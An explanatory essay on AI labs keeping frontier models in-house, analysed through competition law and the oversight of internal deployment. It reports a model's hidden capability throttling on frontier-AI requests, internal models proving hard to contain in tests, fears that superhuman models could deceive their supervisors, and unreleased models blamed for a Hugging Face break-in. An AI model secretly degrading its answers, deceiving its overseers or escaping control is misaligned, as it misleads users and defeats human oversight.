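# AI models kept inside the lab: competition law, self-preferencing and the oversight of internal use

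## Internal-only models and the competition-law terms

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use new models heavily for their own programming and research before selling them. They can also keep a model in-house permanently. By late 2026, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. This practice raises questions under competition law, called antitrust in the US, which limits what a powerful firm may do to its rivals. It also raises questions under AI safety law, which concerns the harm a model could cause, whoever is using it.

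### What a lab sells

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and a lab is a company that trains such models. Being general-purpose matters a good deal for competition because a great many businesses can build on the same model. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* contrasts general models with narrow ones, such as one a bank might train to predict whether a borrower will default. The bank's model could not chat with the borrower about a transaction, while a frontier model can do that as well as write software and summarise a contract.

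Labs mostly sell their models in two ways. One is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. The other is an API (application programming interface), a metered connection for other companies' software. The developer's program sends a prompt, the lab runs the model on computers it controls, and the answer comes back. Stucke and Ezrachi stress that the developer gets no code, training data or weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The lab keeps the model and can slow, change or withdraw it. Some companies, including Meta with its Llama models, have given up much of that control by letting developers download the model.

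### Using a model inside the lab

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and usage exclusively within the developing organization". They also require the system to be performing tasks, which separates deployment from development. The definition therefore covers a model that reviews the company's code every night but not a half-trained model that is still being tested. The wording closely follows *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

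*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "exclusively", arguing that a model can do sensitive work inside the lab while customers also use it, and that for most safety purposes the outside sales make no difference. The paper proposes defining internal deployment by the work the model does: AI research and engineering, generating training data, testing other models, safety research, and maintaining the underlying infrastructure. It uses "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can use, and treats them as a related but separate problem because outsiders can hardly judge what a thief could do with a model they have never tested.

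Charnock and colleagues seem right about safety. In competition law, though, the complaint is only about exclusivity, since a rival who can buy the same model on the same terms has lost nothing. So the subject needs two terms. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also releases it. An internal-only model is one that the company uses but outside customers cannot.

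Models used inside the lab have different safeguards from released ones. A lab trains a public model to refuse harmful requests, then adds content filters and usage rules. Its own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that the company accepts the extra risk because the users are employees rather than strangers, and because it gains performance. Stix and colleagues expect the same trade-off to weaken internal safeguards, though they concede that outsiders have very little evidence about what labs do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. For models that staff use, these include close monitoring and tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It may therefore be fairer to describe OpenAI's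 internal safeguards as different rather than fewer.

The gap in permissions is probably larger. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the lab's servers or alter its production systems. An internal research system may read the private codebase, write experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. An employee with the right access can also rewrite its standing instructions. Two copies of the same model can therefore carry quite different risks, depending on whether they are used inside the lab or by customers.

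An internal-only model escapes the scrutiny that a released model gets from users who complain, researchers who probe it, and journalists and competitors who watch for mistakes. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators learn only what the company chooses to tell them. No one outside the company needs a stable version either, so staff can retrain the model on company code one week and connect it to new tools the next.

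Some labs have since agreed to outside inspection. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies could drop out silently and redact non-public information about themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. All of this is voluntary, and if a lab declined, outsiders would know as little as before.

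### Four ways to withhold a model

People who argue about "withheld" models often mean different things by the term. Suppose a lab called Alder sells a frontier model through an API and also sells Alder Code, a coding tool that runs on that model. Another company, Birch, makes a competing coding tool and pays Alder for the model it runs on.

| Situation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Not yet released | Alder's engineers start using a new model in March, and customers can buy it in September. |
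| Released only to chosen partners | Alder lets twelve banks use a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and turns everyone else away. |
| Sold to everyone except rivals | Hospitals, law firms and shops can buy Alder's model, but Birch cannot, because Birch makes a coding tool. |
| Never offered to anyone | Alder uses a model for years to design its successors and sells access to nobody. |

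Labs ordinarily delay a model's release, since they need time to test it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. But a lab can also keep a model to itself for the model's whole life. While a model remains internal, outsiders can't tell whether the lab will ever release it, and the lab itself may not have decided.

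When a developer releases a model to chosen partners, it becomes less clear whether the model is still internal. Among the definitions that Pistillo collects, Meta's covers only models available exclusively to its own personnel. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also counts a model as internal if a few outside experts can access it. Alder's release to twelve banks falls well outside both definitions. The competition question is whether Alder chose the banks because they run systems that urgently need securing or because none of them makes a coding tool.

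Selling a model to everyone except rivals raises hardly any safety questions specific to internal use, because people outside the lab already use the model. It is mainly a competition-law issue. A lab can also restrict what rivals do with a model without refusing to sell it to them. For example, Stucke and Ezrachi cite terms of service that barred OpenAI's customers from using the model's output to develop competing AI models.

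A model never offered to anyone shuts out Birch along with every hospital and law firm. Stix and colleagues explain why a lab might choose this. The lab could come to gain much more from automating its own researchers than from selling access, and selling would give competitors the same help. Mills also reports a mixed idea, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders benefit through finished products. If Alder did that, Alder Code could run on Alder's best model, which no other toolmaker could buy, even though Alder had not singled out Birch. That case doesn't fit neatly under either "never offered" or "closed to rivals", and it may prove the most important.

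### The vocabulary of competition law

Alder operates in both the upstream market for models, which are an input, and the downstream market for coding tools, which are among the products made with that input. This makes Alder vertically integrated, and it means Birch buys its most important input from a competitor. The arrangement can be good for users, because Alder pays no outside supplier's markup on the model and the designers of Alder Code know the model well. Birch can prosper too, as long as Alder earns more by supplying Birch than it would by taking Birch's customers.

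Stucke and Ezrachi describe how a general model may improve until it handles a task with little customisation. The supplier may then come to prefer selling its own application for that task. Their example is a provider that supplies a model to the language-learning app Duolingo and then launches its own language app.

Self-preferencing means giving one's own downstream business better terms or access than rivals get. Alder could charge Birch more than it charges Alder Code, answer Birch's requests more slowly, or keep its newest model for Alder Code. Stucke and Ezrachi list slower responses and blocked access to the more advanced models among the ways an integrated provider could weaken an unwelcome app. By this definition, Alder would also be self-preferencing, though only temporarily, if Alder Code ran on the new model during the six months between March and September.

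In a refusal to deal, Alder goes further and decides not to supply Birch at all. Birch may be a long-standing customer or one Alder has never supplied, and the difference can matter in court. Charging Birch more than it could ever recover would have much the same effect as refusing.

Foreclosure, the possible effect of such conduct, means denying or worsening rivals' access to an input or to customers so that they compete less effectively. Birch need not go bankrupt to be foreclosed. It may be enough that its tool becomes slower or more expensive. But Alder's refusal does not foreclose Birch if Birch can move to another lab's model within a week without its users noticing.

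A similar question decides whether Alder's model is an essential facility, an input that rivals cannot compete without and cannot reasonably duplicate. The textbook example is the only railway bridge into a city. Stucke and Ezrachi don't use the term, but they give reasons for and against seeing AI models as this kind of bottleneck. A model that has adapted to a developer's users is harder to leave, and other suppliers may also refuse to supply Birch because they want its market for themselves. However, better open models, cheaper computing and easy switching would all make developers less dependent on a single supplier. Their evidence is about the 2024 market, so it cannot settle whether the models of late 2026 are essential facilities.

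Dominance in EU law and monopoly power in US law are the terms for the degree of market power a firm must have before its conduct can be unlawful without any agreement with others. Market power is roughly the ability to raise prices or let quality fall without losing so many customers that doing so is unprofitable. Lawyers often begin with a firm's share of sales, but an internal-only model has no sales to count. A complaint against Alder would probably have to start from the models it does sell, or from coding tools.

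Neither US nor EU law forbids a company to be large or vertically integrated as such. The US offence of monopolisation requires exclusionary conduct as well as monopoly power, and the EU treaties prohibit abusing a dominant position, not holding one. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive AI industry with several rivals in each layer of the supply chain and no firm in more than one layer. Their description is a benchmark for spotting risks, not a legal requirement.

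The kind of withholding also affects what a court could do about it. If Alder sells the model to everyone but Birch, a judge can work from an existing product and the price other customers pay. If Alder has never sold the model, a judge who wanted to help Birch would have to define the product, set the price and decide which safeguards go with it.

### Three views

One view is that a lab is free to keep its models to itself and to use its best model to compete with its own customers. A second is that model providers should follow a neutrality rule, which would bar them from discriminating unreasonably among similar users, including their own businesses. A third is that someone outside the lab must oversee how it uses its strongest models, even if it never sells them.

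Someone could believe that Alder owes Birch nothing and still want inspectors at Alder. Neutrality and oversight are harder to combine, because an inspector who finds that Alder can barely control a model will not want Birch to have it too.

Some of the disagreement is about facts: whether Birch has any alternative, how far the internal models are ahead of those on sale, and whether labs would spend as much on training if they had to share the results. The rest is about the source of the danger. Keeping the model in-house is a sensible precaution if the danger comes mainly from giving many people access to a capable model, but it removes little of the danger if that comes from what the model can do with wide permissions inside the lab.

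## What labs have kept for themselves and whom they have cut off

Labs have withheld models in all four of the ways described for Alder. Most documented cases involve Anthropic, partly because it publishes long accounts of its own restrictions. Other labs may well withhold models in similar ways, so the record is probably incomplete. The clearest case of a model never offered for sale is a specialised drug-discovery system, not a general-purpose model.

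### Models not yet on sale

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, mentions "extensive internal use" before the launch on 9 June 2026. Its examples of staff using the model include a study of a new way to steer a model's behaviour and a change to Claude Code, the coding tool that Anthropic sells. So for a while Anthropic's programmers were improving Claude Code with a model that makers of competing tools could not buy.

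The length of that head start is uncertain. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, estimates the gap between the end of training and public release at more than two months. He inferred this from the launch of an earlier model in the same class and calls it an imperfect measure.

By November 2026, serious safety problems, and not only routine testing, were reportedly delaying the release of some models. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that the newest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that both companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies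 to stop training new models altogether.

These sources are anonymous, but some of the models' abilities are publicly known. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a research version of Claude that nobody outside the company can buy, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. To improve security, Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. Because Mills describes a debate but no decision, these models count for now as unreleased rather than permanently reserved.

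Anthropic also has a commercial reason to value internal use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the prospectus for the company's sale of shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is a commentator's summary of a long document, and a lab can close the loop while still selling its models. Still, a company with this plan benefits from a strong model even if no customer ever pays for it.

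The prospectus also describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty probably gives them some legal freedom to hold back a profitable model.

### Models for chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for those defending important software. Anthropic considered models of this class too dangerous for the public because they were so much better at finding software flaws, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

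Two months later Anthropic launched its next model in two versions with identical weights. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had extra filters for cybersecurity and biology. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 had some of those filters lifted and went to Glasswing partners as an upgrade, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic also promised a wider "trusted access" programme soon.

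For most customers, the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was small. When a filter caught a request, such as one about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. A security firm would have noticed a much bigger difference, because the filters covered its work. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

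Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September and keeps the same split. Only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. Competition lawyers will be more interested in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. It also ran on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic offered it to every customer on its Enterprise plan.

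A company selling a competing scanner could not build on Mythos 5.1 without Anthropic's approval, though its customers could buy an Anthropic product that ran on the model. In September, Anthropic was still preparing the programme through which security specialists would apply to use Mythos 5.1 with fewer cyber restrictions. Selling the product while restricting access to the model is very close to the mixed arrangement in which Alder keeps its best model in-house and sells only Alder Code. Mills reported that arrangement as an idea for the future, but Anthropic had already adopted a version of it for one product.

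Anthropic's safety reason is plausible, because a scanner that proposes repairs for a person to review is harder to misuse than open access to a model that is very good at hacking. Anthropic had also loosened the public model's filters enough that any Fable 5.1 customer could search source code for vulnerabilities, so the rival scanner lost only some of the model's abilities.

### Customers that Anthropic cut off

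The best-known refusals to supply involve models that were on general sale. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes three, all by Anthropic.

Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Claude, was the first customer to lose access. Anthropic cut it off in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic's chief science officer explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings, drawing on a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points to competition as another possible motive. Anthropic had launched Claude Code in February 2025 and was trying to sell it to the same programmers and companies as Windsurf.

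In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said it did this because OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety.

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude. According to Brookings, xAI's staff had been using Claude through Cursor, another company's coding tool, to help train and test xAI's own model.

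All three cases involve a company that trains competing models or was about to be bought by one that does. Birch, by contrast, only makes a coding tool. The company most like Birch is Cursor, which built its tool largely on Anthropic's models. By early 2026, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, and together held over 70% of it. Anthropic had not cut Cursor off when Brookings published its commentary in March. Of the three companies that were cut off, only Windsurf could count as a rival toolmaker losing its supply of models, and its pending sale to OpenAI makes Anthropic's motive hard to establish.

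Labs do write the right to refuse rivals into their terms of service. Brookings quoted these clauses as they stood in March 2026:

| Lab | What a customer may not do | Does it reach a rival coding tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Yes, if Anthropic reads it that way |
| Google | Use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" | Only if the toolmaker also develops a model |
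| OpenAI | Use a model's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Only if the toolmaker also develops a model |

Brookings concludes that every major provider has an explicit policy that lets it disconnect competing app developers. The quoted wording supports this for Anthropic but not really for the other two, whose clauses concern competing models rather than competing apps. A toolmaker that starts training its own model is in a weaker position, because all three clauses could then apply.

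Anthropic's clause also covers much more than Anthropic is known to have used it for. Taken literally, it could cover a company that builds a contract-review tool for law firms on Claude, since Anthropic began selling its own legal tools in February 2026. Brookings gives no example of Anthropic enforcing the clause against such a company, but Anthropic could start doing so without changing the contract.

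Enforcement is difficult. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted in an interview that the company was "not perfectly good" at stopping other model companies from using Claude internally. One reason may be that companies can reach a model through an intermediary, as xAI did through Cursor. The lab sees that Cursor is sending requests, but it may not know which of Cursor's customers is behind them or what that customer is building.

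### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to use the model itself to enforce its ban on building competing models. The original system card announced limits on requests that "target frontier LLM development", meaning work on building large language models like Claude. Its examples were pipelines for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design.

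Customers who asked about hacking or dangerous biology saw a notice that a weaker model had taken over. When customers asked about training a frontier model, Fable 5 still answered, but with deliberately reduced ability and without any notice. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's list of methods. Anthropic could alter the customer's prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model.

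Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures aren't a good guide to the effect on competition, because very few organisations train frontier models. Even limits aimed directly at Anthropic's competitors would affect only a small share of organisations and traffic.

The company gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how severe the risk was. It also wanted to enforce its terms, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would stop even the people most willing to ignore them.

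Critics found the paragraph within hours of the launch. Some objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without the user's knowledge is misaligned, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter as it did for biology. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology and had done so consistently, but he saw the hidden limits as "market entrenchment". Willison, a software developer, disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

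Others objected to Anthropic keeping the ability for itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, wrote that the leading lab was letting itself use its top model for frontier AI research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the episode strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety had been cover for monopolistic behaviour. Goldman collected both comments, along with one from Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. Neyshabur complained that the limits would obstruct people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His complaint seems less well founded, because Anthropic was trying to restrict work on building frontier models, although it warned that its filters would sometimes catch innocent requests.

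Anthropic backed down the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it revised the system card, noting in the list of changes that these limits now worked the same way as the others.

Fable 5 would still not help build frontier models, but customers could now see that it was refusing. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically and users saw a notice of the switch. The API blocked the request by default and returned a reason, but developers could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. The revised card also says that the filters should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

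The apology addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint. Anthropic's staff could use the same underlying model for AI research, while its competitors could not use Fable 5 to build frontier models. That is self-preferencing by the ordinary definition, whatever the reason for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, defended the restriction in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought the secrecy was a serious mistake, but that Anthropic's stopping others from using its models to develop frontier models was entirely legitimate, even if the motive was partly competitive.

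The motive was probably partly competitive. The filters respond to the subject of a request, so they refuse a lab with excellent safeguards just as they refuse a reckless one. That doesn't fit well with a worry about developers who lack safeguards. Anthropic also calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of its own card. But Anthropic would have trouble judging from outside which labs are careful, and a blanket rule is much easier to run.

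It is unclear whether Anthropic kept its filter on frontier model development. The summary of the September card for Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects but doesn't mention frontier model development.

### Labs that use their models to find drugs

A lab can use a model to make something other than software, such as a medicine. The clearest example is Isomorphic Labs, the London drug developer that Google DeepMind spun off. DeepMind had given other researchers access to its AlphaFold systems, which predict the shapes of proteins, and had described them in detail in journals. On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, but kept it private.

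Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* describes what outsiders could learn from Isomorphic's 27-page technical report. One important test is how well a system predicts how strongly a possible drug binds to a protein. Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE did this better than both Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and slower physics-based methods. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is working on open versions of AlphaFold, called it a major advance, particularly for molecules very unlike those in its training data. But he said outsiders knew nothing of the details.

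Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the methods were "profoundly different" from other groups' and hoped the report would spur them on. The company had no plans to explain how IsoDDE worked. It is developing its own drugs and also has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis. For these deals, it has made versions of IsoDDE that draw on different data. The partners therefore get some benefit from the system, but a drug company without a deal cannot simply pay to use it.

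IsoDDE is closer than any frontier model to the case in which Alder never sells its model. But it is a narrow system, so Isomorphic's refusal affects drug developers, not the thousands of other businesses that might want a general model. Others may also catch up. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, saw IsoDDE as a standard to match and then beat, and doubted that its results depended on private data.

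Anthropic has entered the same business, but as a company that already sells its model to drug makers. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up, for a reported $400 million in shares. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* noted that Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie were already using Claude. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase but not the price.

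In June, Anthropic announced drug programmes of its own. They cover only the preclinical stage, before tests in people, and concentrate on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, the company said that this suited its mission and that direct experience would help it build better models and tools for the whole industry. It repeated the second reason in the autumn, when it told Udinmwen (2026) that the way to find the bottlenecks was "to get deeply involved in real drug programs" (*Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*).

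If Anthropic keeps to neglected diseases, it will compete with its customers less than the word "programmes" suggests. But it has no obligation to do so, and its ambitions in biology are large. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area (reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, 2026). Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed this and said life sciences was already one of the company's biggest investments by staff and resources. A spokesperson later said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

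Two people familiar with the work told Reuters that Anthropic had a trust problem, since drug companies using Claude might worry about what the lab would learn from them. This complaint differs from Birch's, because a drug company could have the same model as Anthropic's biologists and still be uneasy about showing its research to a competitor.

It is unclear whether they do have the same model, because the published accounts of the laboratory and the drug programmes do not establish which version of Claude the staff use. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents two experiments relevant to early drug development. The company used Claude Opus 5, which is on general sale, for the one in analytical chemistry. Mythos 5.1 does better on most of Anthropic's biology tests, and outside scientists who pass its vetting can use the model with fewer restrictions. So if Anthropic's biologists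 work with Mythos 5.1, a large drug company can probably get it too. The biologists would have a real advantage over Anthropic's customers if they were using one of the unreleased models that Mills describes, but so far there is no public evidence that they are.

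## The view that a lab may keep its best model

People who would let a lab decide whether to keep its best model to itself mostly start from the ordinary rule that a business can choose its customers. They include competition lawyers who distrust early intervention, technology trade associations and some people at the labs. Their reasons differ, and a reason that justifies withholding a model from everyone may not justify withholding it only from Birch.

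In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data, and that the company had no current plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. On the view that a lab may keep its best model, Model 2 is ordinary research and development, and outsiders have no more claim to it than to a carmaker's prototype.

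### Investment and copying

Training a frontier model is expensive and may fail, so a lab has less reason to try if it must share the model when it succeeds. Suppose Alder can spend $4 billion on a training run that has an even chance of producing a much better model. If success would bring in $10 billion, the run brings in $5 billion on average, which is more than it costs, and Alder goes ahead. Suppose instead that a regulator will make Alder share the model with Birch at a price that cuts the $10 billion to $7 billion. The run then brings in only $3.5 billion on average, so Alder doesn't train the model and Birch gets nothing either. A regulator could easily set the price too low, because it sees the successful model but not the failed runs that the price must also cover.

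The argument also applies to rivals. If Birch can always buy Alder's best model on good terms, Birch and other companies have less reason to build an alternative. The US Supreme Court gave both reasons in its 2004 *Trinko* judgment.

Labs also say that selling access lets competitors copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Variant's *License to Distill* quotes Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese labs did this to Claude on an industrial scale, and Anthropic's claim that copying gives competitors powerful capabilities "at a fraction of the cost". Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he suspects a lab could not fully prevent distillation without making its model much less intelligent. If he is right, a lab can fully protect the model from distillation only by keeping it in-house.

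But the investment argument is much weaker for a model that the lab already sells. If Alder sells the model to hospitals at a price it chose, and Birch pays the same price, Birch's payments help cover the training cost as the hospitals' do. Supplying Birch would hurt Alder mostly by reducing sales of Alder Code. Alder may have counted on those sales when it decided to train the model, so a duty to supply Birch could still reduce investment a little, but it should do so far less than a duty to open up a model like Model 2.

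Distillation is a reason to turn away companies that train competing models, but Birch does not train any. Anthropic makes a similar distinction on its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* Customers may use Claude's outputs to train a tool that sorts or summarises text, but not a general-purpose chatbot.

The point about rivals' incentives is also doubtful. Microsoft added other models to its Copilot assistant to reduce its reliance on OpenAI, even though it had a contract for access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. A small toolmaker that was refused access to a model probably couldn't respond by training a frontier model of its own. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for cheap training, spent an estimated $500 million on development and infrastructure.

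Labs that rely on this argument also have to explain their own use of other people's work. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that critics called Anthropic an awkward messenger on copying because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. If labs deserve the returns on what they build, authors have a similar claim to the returns on their books.

### Efficiency and existing law

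*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) makes the most detailed case that integration is useful. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, mainly studies deals between large technology companies and AI developers. In the best-known deal, Microsoft committed about $13 billion and supplied computing power, while OpenAI supplied the research. Barnett sees this as an efficient division of labour, without which OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up. He thinks critics who compare the deal with an ideal market commit the "nirvana fallacy", and should instead identify a realistic way OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly.

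He also shows that the deal became less exclusive. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only cloud provider in January 2025 and lost its right of first refusal that October. OpenAI licensed its chatbot to Apple and reportedly undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. *Control Capture and Competition* (2026) counters that contracts can give a company the same control as a merger, and that the law should look at the substance of a deal.

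Barnett's evidence applies better to partnerships than to a lab that withholds its model. He considers the deals harmless largely because OpenAI could still supply Microsoft's competitors. He warns that obstructing the deals could drive model development "into the confines of the platforms", so he regards closed, in-house development as a harm caused by bad regulation.

His article also recounts a more general argument that scholars at the University of Chicago made influential. Suppose programmers will pay $100 a month for a coding tool, and making the tool costs $20 on top of the model. If toolmakers compete hard and only Alder has a good enough model, Alder can charge them $80 and collect the whole profit without selling a tool itself. If Birch finds a way to make the tool for $10, Alder can charge Birch more. Refusing to supply Birch would lose Alder money, so if Alder refuses, it probably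 has some other reason, such as protecting quality.

Integration can also lower prices when the toolmaker has market power of its own. Suppose a tool would attract 50,000 customers at $50 a month, and would lose 1,000 customers for each dollar added to the price and gain 1,000 for each dollar cut. Ignore running costs. A separate model supplier would charge the toolmaker $50 per customer, and the toolmaker would add $25, leaving 25,000 customers paying $75. A single company selling both would charge $50, earn more in total and serve twice as many people. Economists call the two separate markups double marginalisation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank sceptical of much antitrust intervention, calls avoiding it "an inherent consequence of vertical integration" in a comment on merger rules (ICLE, 2026).

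The price cut is a benefit, but Alder can achieve it by running Alder Code on its own model, without refusing to supply Birch. The single-profit argument also fails if Birch might one day threaten Alder's model business. Barnett accepts that something like this was at issue in the US government's case against Microsoft, where Netscape's browser was a potential threat to Windows. He agrees that shutting out equally efficient rivals can harm competition, but thinks this is unlikely in AI because several large companies can assemble similar packages of models and products.

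The commercial incentive to withhold a model may be strongest when other labs are close behind. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a long lead does best by selling its model at a high markup. With a narrow lead, it may do better to keep the model and build products that nobody can match using older models. Birch would then be partly protected, because it could find a nearly equal model elsewhere. A lab that withheld its model would probably lose most of its API revenue, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disavowed the idea.

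ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* argues that existing competition law is flexible enough, and that no new rule is needed just because one of the products involved is AI. Its main example is an Italian investigation into Meta, which had built its own AI assistant into WhatsApp. Under existing law, the authority must show that the assistant and the messaging service are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users have no real choice and that the practice can exclude rivals.

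ICLE is also reluctant to presume harm because leadership changes quickly. It reports that ChatGPT's share of worldwide chatbot traffic was about 86% in the year to March 2025 and roughly 65% in January 2026. Meta AI had less than 1%, despite WhatsApp's enormous number of users. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counts more than 250 foundation models developed by 94 companies since 2018 (*Intense Competition Across the AI Stack*, 2025). More than half of those models had open licences.

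These numbers don't show whether Birch has a good alternative to Alder. Visits to chatbots are a poor guide to the market for models that toolmakers buy, and most of the 250 models were probably far from the frontier. ICLE and Barnett aren't independent of each other, since ICLE lists Barnett's article among its own scholarship.

Other writers doubt that existing law is enough. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article, treats refusals to deal as a particular threat in AI and proposes amending the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that waiting too long could entrench the large incumbents. ICLE acknowledges the risk of delay but worries at least as much about acting too soon. Its argument is strongest against a general ban on integration, a much bigger step than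 stopping Alder from singling out Birch.

### Keeping a dangerous model inside

Some lab employees want to keep models in-house because they don't believe anyone can release them safely. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, selling access would give thousands of customers a system that its own developer can't control. A lab that keeps the model in-house at least knows who is using it and can restrict what it connects to. Outsiders can still buy finished products that run on the model.

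Another reason is to avoid speeding up careless developers, which is the reason Anthropic gave for the limits in Fable 5. Anthropic's help page adds that a model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's protections, and that Anthropic could not monitor its use. A general chatbot is both more dangerous than a tool for sorting text and a more direct competitor to Claude, so it is hard to tell from the ban whether safety or competition matters more.

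These arguments support limits on everyone who might use the model, but they do not by themselves explain why the lab's own commercial ventures should be exempt. If Alder's model can deceive the people supervising it, it can deceive the team that makes Alder Code. Keeping a model unreleased also doesn't confine the harm to the lab. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

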